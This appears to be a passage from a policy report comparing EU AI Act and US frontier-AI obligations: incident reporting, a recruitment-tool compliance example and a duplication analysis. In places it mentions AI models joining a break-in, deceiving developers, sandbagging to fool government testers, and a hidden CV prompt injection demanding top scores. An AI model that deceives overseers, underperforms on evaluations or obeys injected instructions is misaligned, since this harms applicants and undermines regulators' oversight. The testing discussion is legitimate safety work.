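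The Act applies most clearly to a model already on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, notes that one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe. It became generally available on 9 July, a week before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing "prior to" a model's release, so a provider can hardly rely on it for later tests of the same model.

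**If the provider plans to release the model**, both readings are plausible. The lifecycle approach favours coverage, particularly if the provider made the new version by further training a model already on sale, because the Commission counts the two as the same model. A completely new model that has never left the company fits the exclusion much better.

The Act's wording makes coverage hardest to establish for a model that stays inside the company. A company's own use of an AI system in the EU counts as "putting into service", which can trigger duties without a sale. The duties for general-purpose models depend instead on placing the model on the market. But recital 97 exempts a company's own model only if it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and only if people's rights aren't affected. A model that writes code for a commercial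 chatbot, or one that breaks into a system holding people's data, may not meet those conditions.

This last group matters for the Hugging Face case because OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes this finding and argues that companies can't assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. She considers the question especially important because companies increasingly use AI to develop AI. If the exclusion covers all internal use, a company could run its most capable model for months as an automated researcher without having to report what went wrong.

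The AI Office may be able to avoid the hardest question for now by basing a case only on the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model took part in the break-in, and the Code covers incidents to which a model contributed only indirectly. This approach wouldn't work for an incident that involved only internal models. The Commission's questions to the two companies suggest that it considers itself entitled to ask, but they don't settle the law.

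American state laws depend less on whether a model has been released. California's SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training and requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use. Huxiu reports that an Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, expressly lists development as one of its triggers, although the main disclosure duties in both states apply only at deployment.

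### Incidents during the American review

A model under US review usually hasn't reached the market yet, so the dispute affects it directly. In the earlier launch timeline, the government has the flagship from 44 to 14 days before general release. Suppose the agent breaks into the Munich hospital 30 days before release, while the provider is running its own final tests.

On the narrow reading of the AI Act, the provider does not have to send the AI Office an incident report. It still has to take the incident into account in the Model Report it submits at launch, because the incident is evidence about the model's risks. On the lifecycle reading, the provider has to send a first report within two or five days, about four weeks before the launch. The AI Office could then ask questions while American officials were still testing the model.

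California could require a report on either reading, so it could learn of an incident in Munich before the AI Office did. SB 53 would cover an agent that deceived its developer during ordinary software tests, even though the model was unreleased. It would not cover the incident if government testers had deliberately tried to make the agent deceive its developer, because the law excludes such evaluations.

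The argument about unreleased models would largely fail if the provider had already given a European company paid early access, because that probably counts as placing the model on the market.

In the other cases, a signatory would do best to report within the Code's deadlines. An unnecessary report takes some staff time and may invite questions, but a missing one could lead to a fine if a court accepts the Commission's lifecycle approach. If the incident happened during US government testing, the confidentiality terms of the US voluntary framework might restrict what the provider can tell the Commission. The Code's exception for national security secrets applies to the Model Report but doesn't expressly cover incident reports. Before handing over a model for testing, the provider should ask for a clause that lets it report incidents to other regulators.

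## What European business customers need

A European company that wants to use AI in hiring or lending needs a finished product that meets the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A frontier model is only a component of that product, even after a US review. US vetting provides some material on cybersecurity but almost none of the other evidence the product needs, because US officials test what malicious users could do with a model, while the high-risk rules cover how a product treats people in a particular use.

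### What a model provider must pass on

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and its acceptable use policy
- its architecture, number of parameters and licence
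- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to build it into a system
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider curated them

Signatories of the Code of Practice must also answer a downstream provider's requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

Teichmann explains that a software firm uses the model's documentation for its own risk assessment, then writes documentation for the finished system. The quality of the second document therefore depends heavily on the first. But Annex XII doesn't require test results for particular uses. A firm may learn how much text a model can process but not whether the model underrates older job applicants, so the firm has to test for that itself.

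### What applies now and what comes later

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, but several other rules already affect companies that sell or use AI products.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as most emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Information for downstream providers | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for older models) |
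| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on sale) |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August. A chatbot that interviews job applicants must therefore already tell them it is an AI system, even though the rules on how fairly it assesses them are a year away.

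Under Article 111(2), as amended in July, the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A firm that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

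This exemption is probably less useful for products built on frontier models, because developers replace those models often. A software firm that moves its tool to a new model may change the tool's design significantly. The firm could keep the exemption by staying on the old model, but only while the developer still offers that model.

### When the model company is responsible for the product

A model company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it builds a recruitment tool and sells it under its own name. The AI Office would then supervise the tool. The office can inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to enforce an order.

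A company can also take on these duties by marketing a general chatbot too broadly. The Act classifies most systems by their intended purpose, which depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

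A personnel manager might ask a general chatbot to rank 50 CVs. If the chatbot's provider advertises it for "every task in your business", the provider may be responsible for a high-risk system, and the employer is only its deployer. If the provider has clearly ruled out recruitment everywhere it describes the chatbot, the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose. The employer then becomes the provider and has to carry out a conformity assessment for a product whose inner workings it can't see.

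The Commission's reading is open to challenge. The draft guidelines acknowledge that intended use differs from reasonably foreseeable misuse, but they partly infer a system's intended purpose from its foreseeable uses. A chatbot company could argue that "useful for many tasks" doesn't mean "intended for choosing employees". The Commission's practical reason for this approach is that a company could otherwise profit from sensitive uses while disclaiming them in small print. The guidelines won't be binding even in their final form, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

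### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer takes over the provider's duties under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

An employer rebrands a system if, for example, it puts its logo on a recruitment tool it bought. Article 25 lets the parties allocate the obligations differently by contract after rebranding, but not in the other two cases. For AI safety components in certain products, such as medical devices, the product's manufacturer is the provider if the system is sold under the manufacturer's name.

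The one-third compute rule for modified models doesn't affect any of this. The employer with the 50 CVs could become the provider of a high-risk system by typing a request, even though it hasn't trained anything.

Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider must help a customer that becomes the new provider by supplying sufficient technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing. It doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A strict usage policy can therefore free a chatbot company both from the high-risk duties and from helping the customer that takes them on.

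### What contracts can and can't do

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and every company that supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in April 2026 that negotiators were extending cooperation duties to model providers and making breaches punishable. The final text lists "AI model" among the things a supplier may provide and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

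Naming models in Article 25 may have clarified the law more than it changed it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats models as one kind of component that the article covers. The threat of a fine matters more, because a small software firm has little power to negotiate with a frontier company. But the firm can't use that threat until December 2027, when Article 25 takes effect along with the other high-risk duties. Until then, it has only its rights under Article 53 and whatever it can negotiate.

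A model company can use its usage policy to opt out of Article 25(2), but not out of the written agreement under Article 25(4). It can still refuse to supply recruitment firms. But if it knowingly sells them its model for recruitment, it shouldn't be able to use a general ban on high-risk uses in its standard terms to avoid making that agreement.

Trade secrets could cause disputes. Article 25(5) protects them when a provider shares information under paragraphs 2 and 3, but doesn't mention paragraph 4. Recital 88 says suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets, so a court would probably protect them under paragraph 4 too. For example, a model provider might let a firm test the model extensively without revealing how it was trained.

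A good contract would also require the provider to warn the firm before updating the model and let the firm stay on a fixed version while it repeats its tests. It should specify what happens if the model becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did under US export controls in June. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts.

### A recruitment tool for a German employer

In an invented example, a Chicago software firm builds a recruitment tool on a San Francisco company's frontier model. The firm sells the tool under its own name to a private manufacturer in Stuttgart in January 2028, after the high-risk duties have begun. The tool reads applications, scores each candidate and recommends whom to interview. This makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system and the manufacturer its deployer.

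The firm can't avoid the high-risk class by leaving the final choice to a person. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) points out that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision that a human makes. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III tools that pose no significant risk, such as one that only converts CVs to a common format. The exemption never covers tools that profile people, such as one that scores applicants on their likely performance. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, wants authorities to apply the exemption narrowly so that it doesn't become a loophole.

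American firms may underestimate how broad the high-risk category is. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that background-check scores, targeted job advertisements and shift-scheduling software may look routine in the United States, but the European Commission presumes they are high-risk.

### Building and testing the tool

The firm must first set up a risk management process that continues for as long as the tool is in use. The firm must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test whether its measures work. One risk is that the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which could disadvantage women who took time off to care for children.

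European standards bodies are writing a standard for this work, prEN 18228. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Once the EU has adopted such a standard and published its reference, a firm that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. As of February, the draft hadn't reached public enquiry.

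The data governance rules require data sets that are relevant to the tool's purpose and sufficiently representative of the people it will assess. Tests on American CVs wouldn't be enough, because German applicants have different qualifications and often list apprenticeships. If the firm trains its own scoring component, the rules also cover that training data. It is less clear how far the firm must examine the frontier model's training data, which it can't see.

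The firm may need to know the applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the tool discriminates by it, and EU data protection law treats such data as especially sensitive. A new Article 4a allows the firm to use the data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The firm must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work, may not pass the data to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends.

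The tool must also be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act sets no minimum score. Overall accuracy can hide how arbitrary a decision is for one person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where equally accurate models disagree about individuals. Suppose the firm trains ten versions of its scoring component, each right about 90% of the time. If six recommend an applicant and four reject her, her result depends largely on which version the firm chose.

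Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole data sets. They recommend training several comparable models, measuring how much their outputs differ on each case and telling deployers which cases are unreliable. The firm can do this with its own scoring component, but it can't retrain the frontier model underneath. It could compare different prompts or model versions instead, but this would capture only some of the possible differences. The legal argument is also uncertain, because Article 13 mentions performance for "specific persons or groups of persons" only "when appropriate", so a provider might argue that results for groups are enough.

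The tool must record events automatically so that someone can trace a bad decision. Its design must let a human reviewer understand its limits, override a recommendation and stop the tool. A reviewer would find that difficult with an unexplained score of 73, especially with 400 applications to process in an afternoon.

Cybersecurity covers attacks on the tool itself. An applicant might use white text to hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to give the highest score. The firm could test for this by adding such instructions to a sample of CVs and checking whether the scores change. If the tool falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, complying with the relevant parts of that law also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover a tool that runs purely as an online service.

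### Selling and monitoring the tool

For recruitment systems, the firm carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. It must appoint an authorised representative in the EU and register the tool in an EU database before selling it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* also lists duties to meet accessibility requirements, correct problems and prove conformity if a national authority makes a reasoned request. Small and mid-sized companies can use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

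After the sale, the firm must collect and analyse information on how the tool performs. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for this monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. The firm must also report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A breach of anti-discrimination rules can count as a serious incident. If the model company had built the tool itself, it would send these reports to the AI Office.

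### What the employer must do

The manufacturer in Stuttgart must follow the firm's instructions, monitor how the tool works and assign trained people to oversee it. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the tool presents a risk, the manufacturer must suspend its use and inform the firm and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it rejects an applicant based on the tool's output, the applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the tool's role.

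The manufacturer will also normally need a data protection impact assessment under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and can base part of it on the firm's instructions for use. If the manufacturer's employees have elected a works council to represent them, German law gives the council a say over guidelines for selecting staff, including those drawn up with AI.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

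Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess how their use could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. A private manufacturer outside these categories is exempt, while a municipal hospital buying the same tool would have to carry out the assessment.

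The hospital would have to describe:

- how it will use the tool in its hiring process
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how staff will oversee the tool
- what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The hospital must finish the assessment before it first uses the tool and update the assessment if any of these points change. It must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

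The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment begins on 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft template for the assessment, developed by the AI Office with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asked for volunteers by 4 December to test the template on their own systems. An accompanying draft notice explains who must carry out an assessment, when to do it and how it relates to the system provider's duties. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans to turn it into an automated online tool.

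Under the amended Article 27, the hospital can refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy relevant parts of it. This should save time on describing, for example, what data the tool uses. The hospital may still have to cover risks that a data protection officer would overlook, such as the risk that a tool handles personal data lawfully but gives low scores to applicants with disabilities.

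### What US vetting contributes

The table below lists who must produce what for the recruitment tool, and whether a US review of the underlying model helps.

| Document or task | Who produces it | Help from US vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the model | Model company | Little |
| Written agreement on cooperation | Model company and software firm | None |
| Risk management and data governance | Software firm | None |
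| Accuracy and bias tests | Software firm | None |
| Logs | Software firm builds the function; whoever controls the logs keeps them | None |
| Human oversight | Software firm designs it; employer supplies trained staff | None |
| Cybersecurity tests | Software firm, with information from the model company | Some |
| Technical documentation, conformity assessment and registration | Software firm | None, apart from any cyber evidence it includes |
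| Monitoring after sale | Software firm, with information from the employer | None |
| Notices to applicants and data protection assessment | Employer | None |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Employer, if it is a public body or provides public services | None |

Even the cybersecurity evidence is a poor match for what the software firm needs, because the federal benchmark measures how well a model can attack, while the firm has to show that its own tool can withstand attacks. A model that is excellent at finding browser flaws could still follow an instruction hidden in a CV.

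CAISI's agent-hijacking tests are closer to what the firm needs. A good result would be useful background for the cybersecurity file if the firm could get it. But the firm isn't a party to the model company's agreement with CAISI, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so the firm is more likely to obtain the model company's own test results. Either way, it still has to test the finished tool, because the tool's prompts and filters could make the model easier or harder to manipulate.

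The US review can't supply much more because officials examine a model before general release, when most firms that will build on it haven't designed their products. Officials can't test how a recruitment tool treats German applicants before the tool exists. The same model might later help a bank assess loans and a school mark exams, and each use would need different data, tests and human oversight. Adding a general bias benchmark to the review would give firms a useful warning but wouldn't replace these tests.

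American employment rules could help the software firm more than the frontier review does. New York City has required independent bias audits of many automated hiring tools since 2023. These audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. For example, if a tool recommends 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.7. A firm that sells its tool in New York may already have a method and staff for measuring bias. It would still need to repeat the work with data suited to German applicants and cover characteristics that the New York audit doesn't, such as age and disability.

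## How much work is duplicated, and how it could be reduced

A US provider that launches a frontier model in both markets faces about 19 tasks, only four of which involve doing the same work twice. Nearly half arise in only one market, so removing every duplicate would still leave most of the tasks. For the largest laboratories, uncertainty about the US process is probably a bigger burden than duplication.

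### The tasks added up

The table assumes that the provider of the flagship model has signed the Code, takes part in the US voluntary framework and sells the model in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's new law, SB 315, goes further than the other two states' laws because, according to METR's guide to frontier AI laws, it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

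| Task | Relation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate training compute | Shared | Each model |
| Protect the model's weights | Shared | All the time |
| Write a safety framework | Shared | Once, then yearly reviews |
| Run the company's own tests for cyber, CBRN and loss of control | Shared | Each model |
| Investigate a serious incident | Shared | Each incident |
| Notify the AI Office and ask US officials whether the model is covered | Repeated | Each model |
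| Report on the model's risks and safeguards | Repeated | Each model |
| Describe the training data publicly | Repeated | Each model |
| File incident reports | Repeated | Each incident |
| Test for harmful manipulation | One-sided (EU) | Each model |
| Engage independent external evaluators | One-sided (EU) | Each model, with exceptions |
| Write technical documentation and inform downstream providers | One-sided (EU) | Each model |
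| Adopt a copyright policy | One-sided (EU) | Once, then upkeep |
| Appoint an authorised representative | One-sided (EU) | Once |
| Give agencies early access and agree on trusted partners | One-sided (US) | Each covered model |
| Summarise risks from internal use | One-sided (California) | Usually every three months |
| File ownership or disclosure statements | One-sided (New York, Illinois) | Once, then renewals |
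| Have an auditor check compliance, from 2028 | One-sided (Illinois) | Yearly |
| Let the AI Office test a model that a US order closes to foreigners | Conflict | Only if both demands coincide |

The count covers kinds of work and doesn't measure how much work each one takes. Testing a model can occupy a team for months, while appointing a representative may take a few days. Someone else could also reasonably split or merge some rows, which would change the count.

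Most of the overlap is between EU and US state requirements. The provider's own tests are the only substantial work known to serve both the EU and the US federal agencies. Repealing the state laws would save the provider little, because the main documents they require are largely shorter versions of the EU ones.

The Illinois audit can't replace the Code's external evaluation. METR explains that the auditor checks whether a company wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. One firm could still do this audit together with the one companies promised in the September accord.

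### What the work costs

The official estimates mostly cover companies and duties other than those in the table. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to about 5% to 9% of the system's value.

Renda and colleagues did the supporting study for the Commission in 2021, using a standard cost model that lists the tasks a rule creates and multiplies the time each one takes by a wage. The results depend heavily on what firms would have done anyway. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models after the study, so it tells us almost nothing about the costs for a frontier laboratory.

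The study is more useful for separating fixed costs from costs per product. It estimated that a firm without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. At the upper figure, setup costs €330,000 per product for a firm with one product and €16,500 per product for a firm with 20.

The estimates for the 2026 simplification also concern smaller firms. When the Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, it expected measures such as simplified technical documentation for small and mid-sized companies to save at least €225 million a year. It made that estimate before Parliament and the member states amended the proposal. OpenAI and Google are too large to qualify for these measures.

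A fiscal analysis prepared for the California Legislature estimated that enforcing SB 53 would cost the state's Department of Justice in the low millions of dollars a year. This doesn't include developers' costs. In Illinois, large developers must cover some of the state's costs by paying a share of its administration fees.

Surveys collect opinions rather than measurements. In a 2025 Strand Partners survey commissioned by Amazon Web Services, about two-thirds of European businesses said they found it hard to understand their responsibilities under the AI Act. Amazon has an interest in lighter rules, and most of the businesses surveyed use AI rather than develop models.

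None of these figures measures the cost of complying with both regimes, and their sum would be meaningless. An outsider would also struggle to estimate the cost of federal vetting. For example, Axios reported that a model under review must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs, but it did not report who pays for this.

The table still shows that newcomers are likely to feel the costs most. They have to pay for a framework, copyright policy and security programme before their first release, while a large laboratory can spread those costs over many releases.

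The thresholds protect some newcomers, but less in Europe than in the United States. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since many companies no longer publish their training compute. Providers of models in the lower group have extra work in Europe, but little of it is duplicated.

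### Duplication or uncertainty

Those who consider duplication a serious burden can point to large differences between rules with similar headings. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that SB 53 and the AI Act have little in common beyond being governance frameworks. One of its main examples is the EU's much broader definition of a serious incident. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap for a frontier provider, because it uses the Act's reporting rules for high-risk systems, while the Code's rules for models are closer to California's.

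CSIS looked at nine frameworks, including the Code, six state bills and a proposal by Anthropic. It found the same four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication in some form, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. The frameworks differ mainly in which models, risks and incidents they cover.

The think tank attributes the similarity to the people involved. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier California bill and then chaired a working group on the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another working group and co-wrote the report that shaped SB 53. Companies and campaign groups also lobbied in several places at once. This makes it plausible that one set of internal procedures can serve several laws, although comparing headings can't show how many hours a company would save.

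State rules have also diverged less than many companies feared. In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that California and New York had aligned their rules so closely that developers didn't yet face the burden that supporters of a federal override had predicted. Illinois has since weakened that argument by adding its audit requirement.

The argument that uncertainty is the greater burden rests largely on the events of June. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who called for a formal process and warned against "a one-off license process." Some in the industry were reluctant to ask the White House what its policy was, for fear it would respond with export controls.

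Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in the same report that the government had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That description was out of date within two weeks, once Fable 5 was back and GPT-5.6 was on general sale. The underlying problem has lasted longer because the framework that followed in August is still secret.

Delay can cost a provider more than paperwork. To use invented numbers, suppose a provider employs 50 compliance staff at $300,000 each, or $15 million a year. The 44-day wait in the earlier launch timeline would cost as much if the new model would have added about $340,000 a day in profit, a modest amount for a company with revenues in the billions. A provider can plan for a delay of known length, but not for one that officials might extend or impose without warning.

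The second argument is stronger for large laboratories and weaker for a company that has just crossed the European threshold and whose models have no hacking capabilities that would interest the NSA. Such a company's main problem is the fixed cost of the European duties, which publishing the American framework wouldn't reduce.

### What a second check is worth

Some repetition makes people safer, because one government may catch what another misses. Suppose the American tests fail to detect a particular dangerous ability 20% of the time, and so do the European ones. If the failures are independent, both governments miss it only 4% of the time:

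0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If the EU simply accepts the American result, the figure goes back up to 20%. Real tests fall somewhere in between. A model that deliberately underperforms could fool both governments, and two agencies that use the same benchmark share its gaps.

Fable 5 is a reminder that more testers can find more problems, since Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that two governments' testers had missed.

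The two governments also have different weaknesses as reviewers. American agencies have intelligence on attackers that the AI Office lacks, while the Commission has less reason to protect an American company's commercial success.

This is a good argument for keeping separate tests, but it doesn't justify most of the duplication in the table, because none of the four repeated tasks is a test. Describing the same training data in two formats won't reveal a dangerous capability. Two agencies may both need to know about an incident, but they could read the same report.

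### Accepting each other's results

Under mutual recognition, each government would accept certain results from the other's testers. Cyber offence is the obvious place to start because it's the only risk that both the Code and the executive order cover. The classified American results would be hard to include, and the US process doesn't produce a certificate that the EU could recognise. The two governments might do better to agree on what a company must record when it runs an unclassified test itself, and then both accept that record.

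Experience with medicines suggests that even this could be slow. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that included recognition of each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they didn't put that part into practice until 2017. Factory inspectors had established rules to compare, whereas testers of frontier models are still working out their methods.

Article 39 of the AI Act allows the EU to authorise foreign assessment bodies to do the work of European ones if their country has concluded an agreement with the EU. This applies to the conformity assessment of high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, but general-purpose models don't go through that procedure. It wouldn't help the Chicago firm with its recruitment tool either, because the firm assesses the tool itself.

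### Joint testing

Government institutes could also test a model together. The provider would set up one secure environment and answer questions from one group of experts, and both governments would see the raw results. Britain and the United States did something similar with Kimi K3. In 2024, the EU and the United States became founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes that has run joint exercises.

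Joint work would make better use of scarce staff. In an October interview reported by InternetUA, EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that testing them properly took highly qualified experts and enough time. Demand for such experts is growing. News From The States (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

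A Chinese model was an easy choice for a joint test because no American company had to share its secrets with a foreign government. The White House might object to a joint test of an unreleased American model, as it briefly did to British testing in September.

The AI Office is also a more awkward partner than the British institute because it enforces the law. A result from a joint test could lead to a fine, so both the provider and CAISI might hold back information. The AI Office and CAISI could reduce this problem by designing tests together but running them separately. That would save the provider less work than running them jointly, but it would keep more of the value of a second check.

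### Common technical standards

A common standard could specify how to run a test, how hard testers must try and what they must record. It could have legal force in Europe because, as with high-risk systems, a model provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. If European standards bodies adopted an international text that NIST also recommended, a provider could design one set of tests for both the EU and the US.

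The main obstacle to reducing duplication is that many of the necessary measurement methods, thresholds and bodies to assess companies don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposal for governing frontier AI, which specifies federal preemption (federal law overriding state laws) in far more detail than these parts. The institute argues that the whole scheme depends on them, and that policymakers would have to build many of them.

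Standards can also take too long to write. European standards for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, came so late that the EU postponed the obligations for those systems, and frontier models change much faster. A standard might therefore work best if it covered what changes least, such as the format of test records, and left benchmarks to a separate list that experts update often.

### California's clause on federal incident rules

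SB 53 already contains a way to reduce duplicate incident reports. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. If it then breaks those rules, it also violates SB 53. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) calls this a safe harbour.

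The clause can be used only if a suitable federal rule exists, and none is publicly known. Guidance documents qualify, so even a voluntary federal scheme could count in principle. But California could hardly designate the secret US framework without reading it and finding reporting requirements in it. A House Republican has introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report serious safety incidents, according to PYMNTS. To qualify, the bill would have to become law and be at least about as strict as SB 53.

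The clause covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports. It also applies only to federal rules, so a developer can't use it to meet California's reporting requirement with its EU report. California's legislators could fix this by letting developers submit a copy of the EU report with a cover page explaining why the incident qualifies under state law.

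### What Congress might do

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by September. Few would directly reduce the duplication between the EU and the United States, but some would change how many layers of US regulation a provider faces.

The bipartisan Great American AI Act, a bill released on 4 June, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of frontier laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the bill, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

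If the freeze covers the frontier laws, the bill could remove several small tasks for the provider in the table, such as the quarterly summaries for California. But the new audits would happen twice as often as the Illinois audit. The bill would simplify the US requirements without necessarily reducing the work, and all the EU duties would remain.

Congress could instead turn SB 53 into a national standard, which would preserve the overlap with the Code. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, also calls for stronger verification, but treats SB 53 as a useful source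 of evidence for later federal policy. Any national law that met the objection would need auditors or government testers, which would add work for companies that currently deal only with SB 53.

Other proposals deal with the power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. This would address the uncertainty that companies complained about in June, but it wouldn't reduce providers' paperwork.

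### Amodei's proposals

In June, Anthropic proposed mandatory independent tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses, according to Quartz (2026). The tests would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, and the government could block or delay dangerous releases. Providers could then use one compute threshold in both the EU and the US, although manipulation wasn't among the four risks the plan covered.

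Anthropic's chief executive went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation based on five principles:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in the laboratories
- speed limits on AI that improves itself
- government control over the pace of frontier development

The first two would bring American law closer to the Code. A company could use more of its European risk assessment in the United States, and the AI Office might get American evidence that isn't classified. Embedded evaluators would be new in both the EU and the United States, though one team's findings could in principle go to both governments.

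The speed limit has no close European equivalent. Amodei suggests that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to the technology writer Michael Parekh. The limit would cover models inside the company, where the AI Act's reach is most disputed. The proposal would probably increase a provider's work but make US requirements more predictable.

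The plan would also suit Anthropic, which would have to change less than its rivals because it has already adopted some of these measures. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for Congress to get the details from someone else.

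Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for legislation but may get little support from the White House. Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

Lawmakers must also decide whether states could add to the requirements of a federal law. Allowing this would protect the stricter state rules, but a provider might then have to comply with federal law as well as the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

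### The EU's push for a global agreement

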